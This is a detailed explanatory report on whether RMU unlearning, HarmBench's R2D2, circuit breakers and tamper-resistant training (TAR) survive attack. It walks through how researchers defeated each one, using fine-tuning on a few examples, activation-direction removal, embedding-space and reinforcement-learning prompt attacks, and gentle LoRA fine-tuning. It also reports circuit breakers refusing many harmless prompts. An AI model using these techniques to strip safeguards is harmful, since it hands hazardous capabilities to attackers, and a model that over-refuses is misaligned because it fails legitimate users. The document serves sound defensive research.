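# How durable are the language-model safeguards built by Mantas Mazeika and his colleagues?

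## Which safeguards are in dispute, and which did Mazeika help build?

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, some of it relevant to weapons, disease and computer intrusion. Developers therefore add safeguards, often further training meant to keep a model from helping anyone do serious harm. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has helped build several such safeguards since 2023. Other researchers have attacked them, often successfully. The dispute is over whether a successful attack shows that the safeguard only hid a dangerous ability, and whether its designers ever claimed it would withstand an attack that strong.

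Durability matters most for open-weight models, whose learned parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and change. A company can quickly fix a fault in a model it runs on its own computers, but not in copies that other people already hold.

### Who made what

The work starts from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), published in October 2023 with Mazeika as one of 21 authors. The paper studies a model through its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. A lot of earlier work had tried to explain models through single neurons and small circuits, but this paper looked for patterns across whole populations of neurons. To find the pattern associated with a concept such as honesty, the researchers gave a model contrasting prompts, recorded its activations and fitted a simple linear model to them. They called this step reading. In the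 second step, control, they altered the activations to change what the model did. Their methods raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), keeps the same two steps. The approach is attractive for safety work because, if harmful content has a recognisable pattern inside the model, training can act on that pattern without anyone having to anticipate every bad request. But an attacker who can see the activations can look for the pattern too.

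HarmBench followed in February 2024, with Mazeika as first author. It is a standard set of harmful requests and attacks for testing whether models comply. Its main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, including their own defence, R2D2, which trains a model to refuse while an automated text attack keeps adapting to it.

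The same year, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of knowledge that serves as a proxy for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. The paper also introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Mazeika is listed near the middle of its more than fifty authors. RMU was also called CUT, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which still uses the test, gives both names.

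Mazeika had a larger part in the last of these projects. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a safeguard against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, were the project's joint senior advisers.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is usually included in this dispute, but Mazeika is not one of its ten authors, who came from Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety. Its defence disrupts a model's activations when the model starts to produce harmful output; the main version is Representation Rerouting (RR). The method builds on representation engineering and RMU, and Zou and colleagues tested it against R2D2 on HarmBench. Successful attacks on circuit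 breakers are therefore evidence about an approach Mazeika helped to start, but he is not responsible for the paper's claims.

### What an attacker can reach

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the temporary values it computes while processing a particular text. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, usually on much less text, at a small fraction of the original cost.

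Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, further reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes a large weight matrix, W, and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Attackers and defenders both use the technique, and the circuit-breakers team installs its defence through it.

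Training a safeguard into a model usually requires two sets of text. The forget set holds content the safeguard should suppress, and the retain set holds content it should leave intact. Li and colleagues took their biology forget set from the scientific papers behind their test questions, and their cybersecurity forget set from filtered passages on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also collected ordinary biology and computing texts for the retain sets, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because material close to the forget set could reteach the model what it was meant to lose. The test scores below show the drawback of using Wikipedia text.

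Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. With text access, they type prompts and read replies, though they may use a computer search to find the prompts. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can also adjust the numerical vectors fed to it instead of choosing words, which is called an embedding-space attack, or edit its activations partway through the computation. The deepest access is to the weights, and an attack that changes them, usually by fine-tuning, is called a tampering attack. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all three kinds of access.

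A defence can hold at one level of access and fail at the next because each deeper level frees the attacker from a constraint. An attacker limited to prompts has to use words, and perhaps no string of words will return the activations to where they were before the safeguard was added. An attacker who can edit the activations directly does not need such a string, and one who can fine-tune the model can undo the safeguard's training.

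*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports results for a single model. Without a safeguard, the model answers 64.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. RMU lowers that to 28.0%, where guessing would score 25%. The score is 27.4% under an optimised text attack, so the safeguard holds against that attack. Removing a direction from the model's internals raises the score to 61.2%, and pruning, which disables selected weights, raises it to 53.9%. The recovered share is the part of the accuracy removed by a safeguard that an attack brings back. It is (61.2 − 28.0) / (64.5 − 28.0), or 91%, for the internal edit and 71% for pruning. The text result is limited evidence of durability, since failing to find a prompt that works does not prove that none exists.

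Each team designed its safeguard against a particular kind of attacker, and these differ enough that a "broken" safeguard may have failed to stop an attack its designers never tried to prevent.

| Safeguard | Attacker it was designed for | Outside the design |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Someone with text access through a provider's service, who sees replies and the model's scores for them | Fine-tuning after the weights are public |
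| R2D2 | Someone running automated text attacks | Edits to activations or weights |
| Circuit breakers | Someone using text attacks, embedding-space attacks or edits to activations | Fine-tuning; conversations of several turns |
| TAR | Someone who fine-tunes the weights on a limited computing budget | Text attacks; retraining at close to the cost of building a new model |

Li and colleagues did not design RMU to withstand fine-tuning because a company can let customers fine-tune a model on its servers, then apply RMU before putting the model into service. They acknowledge that this does not protect a model whose weights are public, since an attacker can fine-tune it after RMU has been applied.

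How well circuit breakers hold up depends heavily on the kind of attack. In their designers' own tests on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, attacks through text, embeddings and activations succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Tamirisa and colleagues then fine-tuned the protected model in five ways, and attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average. The two tests used different sets of prompts, and Tamirisa's team had a competing method to promote, though the team included Andy Zou, the first author of the circuit-breakers paper.

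### How to read the scores

WMDP has 3,668 questions with four options each. Experts wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000, and screened out anything sensitive, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, not the dangerous knowledge itself. The model's answer is whichever of the four letters it gives the highest probability. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues also tested the model on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to release. Its accuracy on those was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, before and after RMU.

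Small differences between scores near 25% mean little. The biology part has 1,273 questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), and on a test of that length, luck alone can move a guesser's score by two points either way. A model with a high score may know many facts but still be unable to combine them into a workable plan.

A low score shows only that the model picked the wrong multiple-choice answers. The model may lack the knowledge, hold it in a form that its later layers cannot use, or produce noise whenever the topic comes up. The internal edit described above helps to distinguish these cases because it gives the model no biology to learn from, so the 33 points that came back must have depended largely on knowledge still in the weights. Fine-tuning on hazardous text is harder to interpret because it may teach the model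 the material again. Li and colleagues themselves conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects that Mazeika also co-wrote, is used to check how much a safeguard reduces a model's general knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, RMU lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 57.1% and the WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%. The overall MMLU score can hide larger losses in individual subjects. CUT lowered the same model's virology accuracy from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is worse than guessing and a large enough drop for a medical student to notice, while the overall score fell by only a point and a half.

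The attack success rate measures something else: whether the model goes along with a request. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours. Suppose an attack produces N test prompts for a behaviour y. The model f answers each prompt xᵢ, and a classifier c marks the answer 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not:

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

For most behaviours, a clear attempt by the model counts as a success even if the content is wrong. A request for spyware that yields broken code still scores 1. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its competence, so the success rate does not show how much real help an attacker would get. They also found that the length of the replies alone could shift the rates in earlier studies by up to 30%, so they fixed the length.

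An average success rate over many attacks can be misleading, because an attacker needs only one that works. In the circuit-breakers team's tests of R2D2, the kind of attack it had been trained against succeeded 7.8% of the time, while another text attack, which uses a language model to write its prompts, succeeded 68.7% of the time.

### Why security researchers expect defences to fail

This happened first in image recognition. Researchers found in the early 2010s that changes to a picture's pixels too small for a person to see could make a network mislabel it. Many defences followed, and their designers typically tested them against existing attacks. Other researchers then wrote adaptive attacks, each designed to break a particular defence using knowledge of how it worked. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied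 on obscuring the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to adjust the pixels, and left the underlying weakness in place. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen more defences, whose designers had tried to run adaptive attacks themselves.

The circuit-breakers paper grants that robust image recognition remains an open problem, but argues that language models might be easier to defend. An attacker has to change only one decision by an image classifier, whereas a language model generates a harmful answer in many steps, and the defence can interrupt any of them. This argument is reasonable for attacks that work through the prompt, but weaker when the attacker can change the model's weights. Attacks on image classifiers broke the defences even without changing the weights, by altering the picture.

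## Do RMU and circuit breakers remove dangerous abilities or only block access to them?

RMU mostly blocks access. Researchers have restored nearly all the test accuracy RMU removes, using material that could not have taught the model the answers. Circuit breakers are harder to classify, because their designers wanted to stop a model from producing harmful answers, not to erase what it knows. Attackers have got past circuit breakers too, most recently with text prompts.

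### How RMU scrambles hazardous text

RMU is a short round of fine-tuning that makes a number, the loss, as small as possible. The loss has two parts:

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

h(x) is the model's activations at one chosen layer when it processes a text x, and h₀(x) is the same for an untouched copy of the model. The first part pushes the activations on forget-set texts, x_f, towards c·u, where u is a random vector fixed throughout training and c scales it. The second part penalises any departure from the untouched copy's activations on retain-set texts, x_r. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

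Li and colleagues found that they needed to change weights in only three layers, the chosen layer and the two before it. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, so training leaves the other 29 unchanged.

CUT, the first version of RMU, was meant to make the model process hazardous text as a novice would. It compared the model's activations when a prompt called it a novice in, say, bioterrorism with its activations when a prompt called it an expert, then pushed its activations on hazardous text in the novice direction. Further experiments showed that the direction hardly mattered. Scores fell because training made the activations much larger, so RMU dropped the novice idea and used a random direction. In a model treated with RMU, hazardous text produces oversized activations that the later layers cannot use, and the model often writes gibberish instead of responding like someone who never studied the subject.

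Li and colleagues nevertheless had some evidence that the knowledge was gone. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the correct answers off the model's activations, and at every layer the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They concluded that the method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". They also ran an automated search for prompts on Yi-34B, a larger open-weight model. The search extracted the answers from the original model in under 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the protected one after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. It covered only two questions, one on biology and one on cybersecurity.

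When Mazeika and his colleagues fine-tuned a protected model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. This could mean that the safeguard had only blocked access to the knowledge, but the model may instead have learned the material again from the forget set.

### What ten examples bring back

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, designed their tests to rule out relearning. They counted unlearning as a failure if an attacker could restore substantial accuracy either without changing the weights or by fine-tuning on text largely unrelated to the missing knowledge. They attacked the protected Zephyr-7B that RMU's developers had released, and trained two other versions for comparison. One used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the hazardous answers less probable. The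 other used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of safety training, to make the model prefer a refusal to a correct hazardous answer.

| Accuracy (%) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, before the safeguard | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| WMDP biology, after the safeguard | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| After removing activation directions | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
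| After pruning selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| With an optimised text prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| MMLU after the safeguard (58.1 before) | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

Fine-tuning on ten examples recovered 92% of the performance lost to RMU [(61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9)], compared with 80% for DPO and 66% for NPO. With a thousand examples, all three models recovered fully.

The 31.7-point rise means about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273. The retain set covers general biology, so it is somewhat related to the test, but ten passages cannot contain the answers to 400 questions. Most of that knowledge must have been in the weights before the fine-tuning, which stopped whatever was disrupting it.

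Removing activation directions, which requires no training, supports the same conclusion. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and protected models, found a direction at each layer that separated them, and deleted it while the protected model ran. The score rose to 64.7%, slightly above its level before the protection was added. An attacker who has the original model has no reason to break the protected one, but the team also devised a version of the edit that does not need the original.

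The probes found nothing because they read activations, which RMU ruins while leaving most of the weights unchanged. Łucki and colleagues tried a similar technique, decoding an answer from each layer. Their best result was 31.8% for RMU, compared with 48.2% for DPO. The original probe result was sound, but it could not show what knowledge remained in the weights.

The original prompt search failed for a related reason. It works by measuring how small changes to a prompt affect the model's output, and RMU's noise disrupts that measurement, much as the image defences of the 2010s hid the gradient. Łucki and colleagues redesigned the search to find a prefix that keeps the model from detecting the hazardous topic, and the multiple-choice score rose to 53.9%. They needed the model's weights to find the prefix, which is more access than RMU's designers had assumed an attacker would have. Even with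 the prefix, the model's written answers were often wrong and overconfident, so the score overstates how useful the model would be to an attacker.

Some attacks need only the kind of access RMU was designed for. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and another unlearning method, LLMU, by rephrasing the questions or putting five worked examples before them. Accuracy rose more than tenfold in some cases. A rise that large is possible only from a score below 10%, and guessing earns 25%, so part of the gain may have come from getting the model to give a usable answer at all. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, report that jailbreaks written by people also get past RMU, although it resists many automated attacks. They cite later work by Nathaniel Li, first author on the RMU paper, with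 a different team.

NPO held up better than RMU against every attack in the table, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points, compared with one point for RMU. Both differences would make sense if RMU changes very little in the model. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because RMU's developers had tuned their own model, while Łucki's team had to build the NPO version.

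Deeb and Roger tested this with facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Any knowledge of the last fifth that returned must have survived the unlearning. As a check, they trained a model on part of a list of invented names and birth years that it had never seen. Its best score on the remainder was 31.2%, so learning some of the facts did little to reveal the others.

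Mostly using Llama 3 8B, they retrained models that had been treated with RMU or one of two other methods. With each method, the models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy an untreated model reached after the same retraining. The 88% is a ratio of raw scores, which include correct guesses, so it makes the attack look more successful than the recovered share used above would. When they strengthened RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the knowledge they wanted to keep had fallen to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material.

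*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), a later comparison, tested eight unlearning methods against five attacks on the input and six on the model's internals or weights. The methods included RMU and a version of circuit breakers trained to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology. Łucki and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of that work, report that all eight methods were vulnerable to some extent.

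A co-author of both the RMU and circuit-breakers papers has moved towards the critics' view. In an online discussion in 2024, he wrote that the aim had been to remove knowledge, but that he had gradually come to see RMU as closer to circuit breaking, with only a bit of unlearning. In his account, RMU destroys some information the model needs to function on a topic, and an attacker can restore it. He was unsure whether true deletion would be the better safeguard. Deeb and Roger also grant that safety doesn't strictly require removing information if a developer can make it hard enough to reach. Nobody has shown that RMU makes information hard to reach for someone who has the model's weights.

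### How circuit breakers interrupt an answer

Circuit breakers use the same two-part design, with a different target for the harmful text. In the notation above, with x_s for a text from the harmful set, the loss for Representation Rerouting is

L = a·max(0, cos(h₀(x_s), h(x_s))) + b·‖h₀(x_r) − h(x_r)‖

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. Training therefore turns the model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction, and the max(0, …) stops the push once they are at a right angle to it. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting (a) and ends with equal weight on rerouting and retention (b). Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's fixed random target, but training failed to converge.

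The harmful set used to train circuit breakers consists of harmful answers, often without the requests that would prompt them. The requests are left out because a model that already refuses them would never reach the state that the training is supposed to disrupt. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama-3, extra examples of proper refusals.

To see how circuit breakers work, Zou and colleagues gave the protected Llama-3 the opening words of a harmful answer. Its activations began to diverge from the original model's at layer 10, before it had generated any words of its own. The protected model seems to detect harmful content as it appears and then disrupt its own processing. Their results from training circuit breakers on a single category of harm fit this interpretation. Protection in other categories depended largely on how close they were to the training examples,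 and training on cybercrime alone generalised less well than training on a broad category of illegal activities.

If circuit breakers are in effect a detector, a separate detector might work as well. Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the study of unrelated facts, publicly gave a 70% chance that a good probe would match or beat them. Zou and colleagues then compared the two, setting the probes to refuse harmless requests about as often as the circuit breakers did. Across five test conditions, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded an average of 6.8% of the time against the better kind of probe and 3.1% against circuit breakers. On Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, the figures were 14.3% and 11.2%. Roger acknowledged that the predictions he could now check had mostly been wrong. The comparison favoured the probes, since the attacks did not try to fool them. Circuit breakers therefore blocked attacks better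 in these tests, but the results don't show whether the dangerous knowledge remains in the model.

### Attacks on circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues' boldest original claim was that circuit breakers resist embedding-space attacks. In their tests, these attacks succeeded on 15.7% of requests to the protected Mistral model and 9.6% of those to the protected Llama-3, down from 92.1% and 80.4% without circuit breakers. The attacks succeeded 46.3% of the time against R2D2, the HarmBench team's defence, which is also built on Mistral. Zou and colleagues used R2D2 to argue that training against particular attacks generalises poorly. R2D2 also scored lower on a conversation test, with 6.00 out of ten against 7.53 for Mistral with circuit breakers.

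Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the embedding-space attack had been weak, because in image recognition an attacker who can change the input without limit should always succeed. They kept the original team's code but changed how the attack adjusted the vectors and where the vectors started. Its success rate rose to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3. They then sampled up to 20 answers per request at intervals during the attack and counted a request as broken if any answer was harmful. By this measure, the attack broke every request on both models.

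Much of the last jump comes from the counting rule. As an illustration, if each answer had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, 20 answers would include at least one harmful answer 64% of the time, and at 20% each they would do so 99% of the time. In practice, answers from a single attack are not independent. The rule is still a fair model of someone running a downloaded model at home, who can easily generate 20 answers but has to recognise which one is any good. The 57.2% and 51.7% figures are better for comparing the defence with the original claim, and even they show that most of the claimed protection is gone.

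Three models without circuit breakers also failed on every request under the full attack, so the result shows neither an advantage nor a weakness specific to circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler did not report how undefended models fare when each attack gets only one answer, so it's hard to say how much protection circuit breakers provide in that case. They agree with Zou and colleagues that embedding-space attacks are unrealistic against a closed service, and consider them relevant mainly to open-weight models.

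The research group Confirm Labs published its own tests in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* a few days after the code and models came out. It found the protected model moderately vulnerable to an attack that aimed for a different opening to the harmful answer than the original tests used. A prompt search guided by the model's internal activations broke it easily, even when the prompts had to read as fluent text. This second attack targets the mechanism directly, because circuit breakers work by changing those activations.

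Confirm Labs also found that refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4% to 38.5%, a side effect the original paper had largely missed. Zou and colleagues had reported a much smaller rise on Llama-3, from 2.2% to 6.2%. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of prompts. The original team used conversations with ordinary users, while Confirm Labs used OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A detector that reacts more to topic than to intent would do well on the first test but badly on the second, and would refuse some legitimate questions from people such as chemistry teachers.

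The most damaging result for circuit breakers comes from an attack that needs no access to embeddings. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write attacking prompts, scoring each attempt and updating the model's weights. It succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried against circuit breakers, and they checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not just fooled the automatic judge. The most similar attack in the original circuit-breaker tests, in which a language model also wrote and revised its prompts, had succeeded 7.5% of the time on Llama-3 and 23.3% on Mistral.

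Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take. Circuit breakers may therefore still deter a casual attacker. Their explanation for the failure is less convincing than the result, because they group circuit breakers with defences that are trained on a fixed set of attacks and fail against new ones. Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers precisely to avoid depending on known attacks. A better explanation may be that the detector learned to recognise harmful answers from a limited set of examples, and a persistent attacker can find harmful answers that don't resemble them.

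## Does tamper-resistant training survive independent testing?

TAR was less durable than its developers first claimed. In August 2024 they reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text. By December another team had recovered most of the missing knowledge in 1,000 steps, in some cases just by repeating the developers' own attacks. The developers now claim resistance to hundreds of steps, but they did not test that claim against the attack that worked most reliably.

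### How TAR trains against an attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues train TAR in two stages. The first installs a fairly ordinary safeguard called Random Mapping, which works much like RMU but assigns a separate random vector to each token (a word or piece of a word) and acts on every layer. On its own, Random Mapping lowered Llama-3-8B's WMDP biology score from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average.

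The second stage is meant to make the safeguard last. For hazardous biology, it repeats this cycle 750 times:

1. Run a simulated attack on the current model: 64 steps of fine-tuning, mostly on hazardous text.
2. At several points during the attack, measure how uncertain the attacked model is about other hazardous text, which the attack has not used.
3. Calculate which change to the weights would make the attacked model more uncertain.
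4. Return to the model as it was before the attack and apply that change, together with one that protects performance on the retain set.

Over many cycles, this training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

λ₁·E[−H(attack(θ))] + λ₂·R(θ)

θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. H is the attacked model's uncertainty about hazardous text, and E averages over the attacks. R is the retain loss. It adds the model's ordinary prediction error on retain-set text to the squared distance between its activations on that text and its activations before the second stage began. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resisting attacks and keeping the model useful.

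The calculation in step 3 is approximate. An exact one would require tracing how a small change in the starting weights alters all 64 updates that follow, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift, attack(θ) = θ + δ, and assumes that a change that helps at the shifted weights also helps at the original ones. The idea comes from meta-learning, which is usually used to find starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly, but Tamirisa and colleagues used it to look for starting weights from which one subject is hard to learn.

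In biology, Tamirisa and colleagues trained against six simulated attacks. Two of these switched from harmless to hazardous text partway through, because attacks that combined both kinds of text had broken earlier versions of TAR. Training against these two cut the average score after such attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that developers can patch individual weaknesses. Developers can do this only before release, though, and only for attacks they already know about.

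### Why uncertainty works better than error

An attacker fine-tunes a model to lower its cross-entropy loss, which is −log p when the model gives probability p to the correct next token. Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious defence, which is to train for starting weights that leave this loss as high as possible after an attack, and ran into two problems. The loss has no upper limit, so training can become unstable. Training also met the goal only superficially. The attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, so the defence barely hindered an attacker who kept going.

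They got better results by maximising entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where the sum runs over every token the model could produce next. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, which for Llama-3's 128,256 tokens gives log(128,256), or about 11.76. A model that spreads its probability this evenly can't give the correct token a high probability, so the attacker's loss stays high too. By the end of training, entropy was high throughout the simulated attacks. In one longer test of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,100 for the correct token.

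### What the developers claimed

In the August 2024 paper's tests of TAR, the WMDP biology score after fine-tuning averaged 31.3% across 28 attacks. TAR also lowered the MMLU score from 67.3% to 54.9%, while RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's by about one point. Those MMLU scores exclude biology-related subjects, so they don't measure any loss of ordinary biological knowledge.

Developers can trade some of this protection for usefulness. In the current version of the paper, reducing λ₁ to a quarter of its standard setting raises the MMLU score, a measure of general knowledge, by 7.8 points, from 54.7% to 62.5%. It also weakens protection, raising the average after attack by 4.7 points, from 35.2% to 39.9%.

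Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to make refusals harder to remove. This version rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. They then fine-tuned several protected models in five ways on 541 conversations in which an assistant goes along with harmful requests. TAR's results were much weaker here than for biology.

| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning (%) | Attack success after fine-tuning (%) | Conversation score (out of 10) |
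|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7 | 72.5 | 8.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.4 | 84.8 | 8.0 |
| R2D2 | 25.0 | 78.3 | 6.0 |
| TAR | 31.4 | 63.9 | 6.3 |

Of the four defences, circuit breakers resisted attacks best before fine-tuning and worst after it. TAR had the lowest attack success rate after fine-tuning, but only 8.6 points below ordinary refusal training, and it was the easiest to attack before fine-tuning. The R2D2 result is harder to compare because R2D2 was built on Zephyr-7B and the other three on Llama-3-8B.

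### Repeating the developers' attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google tested the biology version of TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They left out the refusal version because even its developers had reported only a small benefit. Some of the team had also worked on Łucki's attacks on RMU.

They first repeated three of the original attacks on the released model, using the developers' own code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which here determines the order in which the model sees the training text. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best score was above 60%, not far from the undefended model's score of about 70%. The results varied widely and the original figures fell within their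 range, so Tamirisa's team had reported real results. However, an attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best model.

Repeating an attack takes little compute. In the conference version of the paper, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) estimate that each of these attacks takes fewer than 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by a common rule of thumb took around 7 × 10²³ operations. A single attack therefore uses roughly a millionth of the compute of the original training, and even hundreds of attempts would use far less than TAR was supposed to withstand.

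### Why a gentler attack succeeds

Qi's team then examined why some attacks on TAR failed. In those runs, the attacker's loss jumped during the first few steps because the gradients, which determine how far each update moves the weights, were extremely large. They suspect that these large updates damaged the model before it could recover the hazardous knowledge. If so, an attacker could get past TAR by keeping the early updates small.

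They designed an attack that did this with almost the same computing budget. The loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. Switching from the developers' custom training code to a widely used public library also made attacks more reliable, even with the same nominal settings.

Their explanation fits a limitation that Tamirisa and colleagues report. When TAR keeps the model's score on hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general knowledge is usually poor too. This suggests that TAR often protects the hazardous knowledge by letting fine-tuning wreck the whole model, and that an attacker who avoids the damage can have both the knowledge and a working model. Tamirisa and colleagues regard the damage as the attacker's problem.

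Tamirisa's team has some contrary evidence from a test in which the attacked model's entropy stayed close to its maximum for about 200 steps, far beyond the 64 steps used in training. They take this as a sign that the method works as intended. Both accounts could be right, because every simulated attack in TAR's training began at full strength, which could have made the model resistant to abrupt attacks but left it open to gradual ones.

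The gentler method also worked with text from the retain set, which TAR's developers had chosen because it was safe for the model to know. Łucki's team had found the same weakness in RMU using only ten passages, whereas this attack drew on a set of 42,426, all selected for relevance to biology. So much text could have taught the model some of the answers, but it is unlikely to explain most of the recovery because the developers had separated it from the material they wanted the model to forget.

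Qi and colleagues ran similar tests on RepNoise, which another team had designed to keep fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals, and found problems like TAR's. Repeating the original attacks with new random seeds broke the defence in several cases, and fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

### Problems before any fine-tuning

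Some of the hazardous knowledge in TAR's first public model, from August 2024, could be recovered without changing the weights. In the standard WMDP format, the model scored 24.0%, about as well as guessing. When Qi's team put the same questions into Llama-3's usual chat format and read the model's full answers, it got more than 45% right. In the standard format, just adding the marker that normally opens a text raised the score to 39.8%.

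Tamirisa's team traced the weakness to the retain set, which contained a lot of biology text that should have been in the forget set. They cleaned the data and released a new model in October. The repair worked, in that the model's score stayed close to 25% in every format Qi's team tried. But the October model often produced nonsense when asked 100 basic, harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts a text less accurately. The October model's answers averaged 16.4, compared with 5.0 for the August model and 3.8 for the undefended one.

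The damage extended well beyond biology:

| Score (%) | Undefended Llama-3-8B | TAR, August 2024 | TAR, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

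Most of this damage didn't show up in MMLU scores. A model can do reasonably well on MMLU by ranking four answer letters, but it has to write several coherent lines to solve a mathematics problem, and the TAR models often wrote gibberish. Qi's team ran each test of usefulness with and without the opening marker in the prompts and reported the better score, so the table probably doesn't exaggerate the losses.

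Both TAR models also answered harmful requests more often than the undefended model did. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training undid some of the model's earlier training to refuse. A developer who used TAR to restrict knowledge of biological weapons could so make the model more likely to help with other kinds of harm.

### What an average hides

The 31.3% average made TAR look more secure than it was. The average covered 28 biology attacks, 20 of which fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. Only two of the attacks used LoRA, and both teams found that LoRA largely broke the safeguard.

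An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 26 attacks leave the model at 27% and two bring it up to 65%:

(26 × 27 + 2 × 65) / 28 = 29.7%

The average is less than five points above guessing, but the defence is broken. Adding more failed attacks to the test would lower the average without making the model any safer. Averaging repeated runs of one attack causes the same problem. Runs that end at 27%, 27% and 62% average 38.7%, although the last one succeeded.

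An average can still help estimate how often someone who knows nothing about TAR would get past it by accident, but the mix of attacks should then resemble how people actually fine-tune models. LoRA is popular because it takes little compute, so using it in only two of the 28 attacks probably gives it too little weight.

Qi and colleagues recommend that researchers making security claims report the worst result over several random seeds and state exactly which attacks a defence covers. They compare this with how safes are certified. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover other tools or longer attempts.

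### The developers' reply

Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper in February 2025 and accepted much of the criticism. They acknowledged the contaminated retain set and reported results for newly trained models. The two teams had been in contact, and each thanked members of the other, including Mazeika, in its paper.

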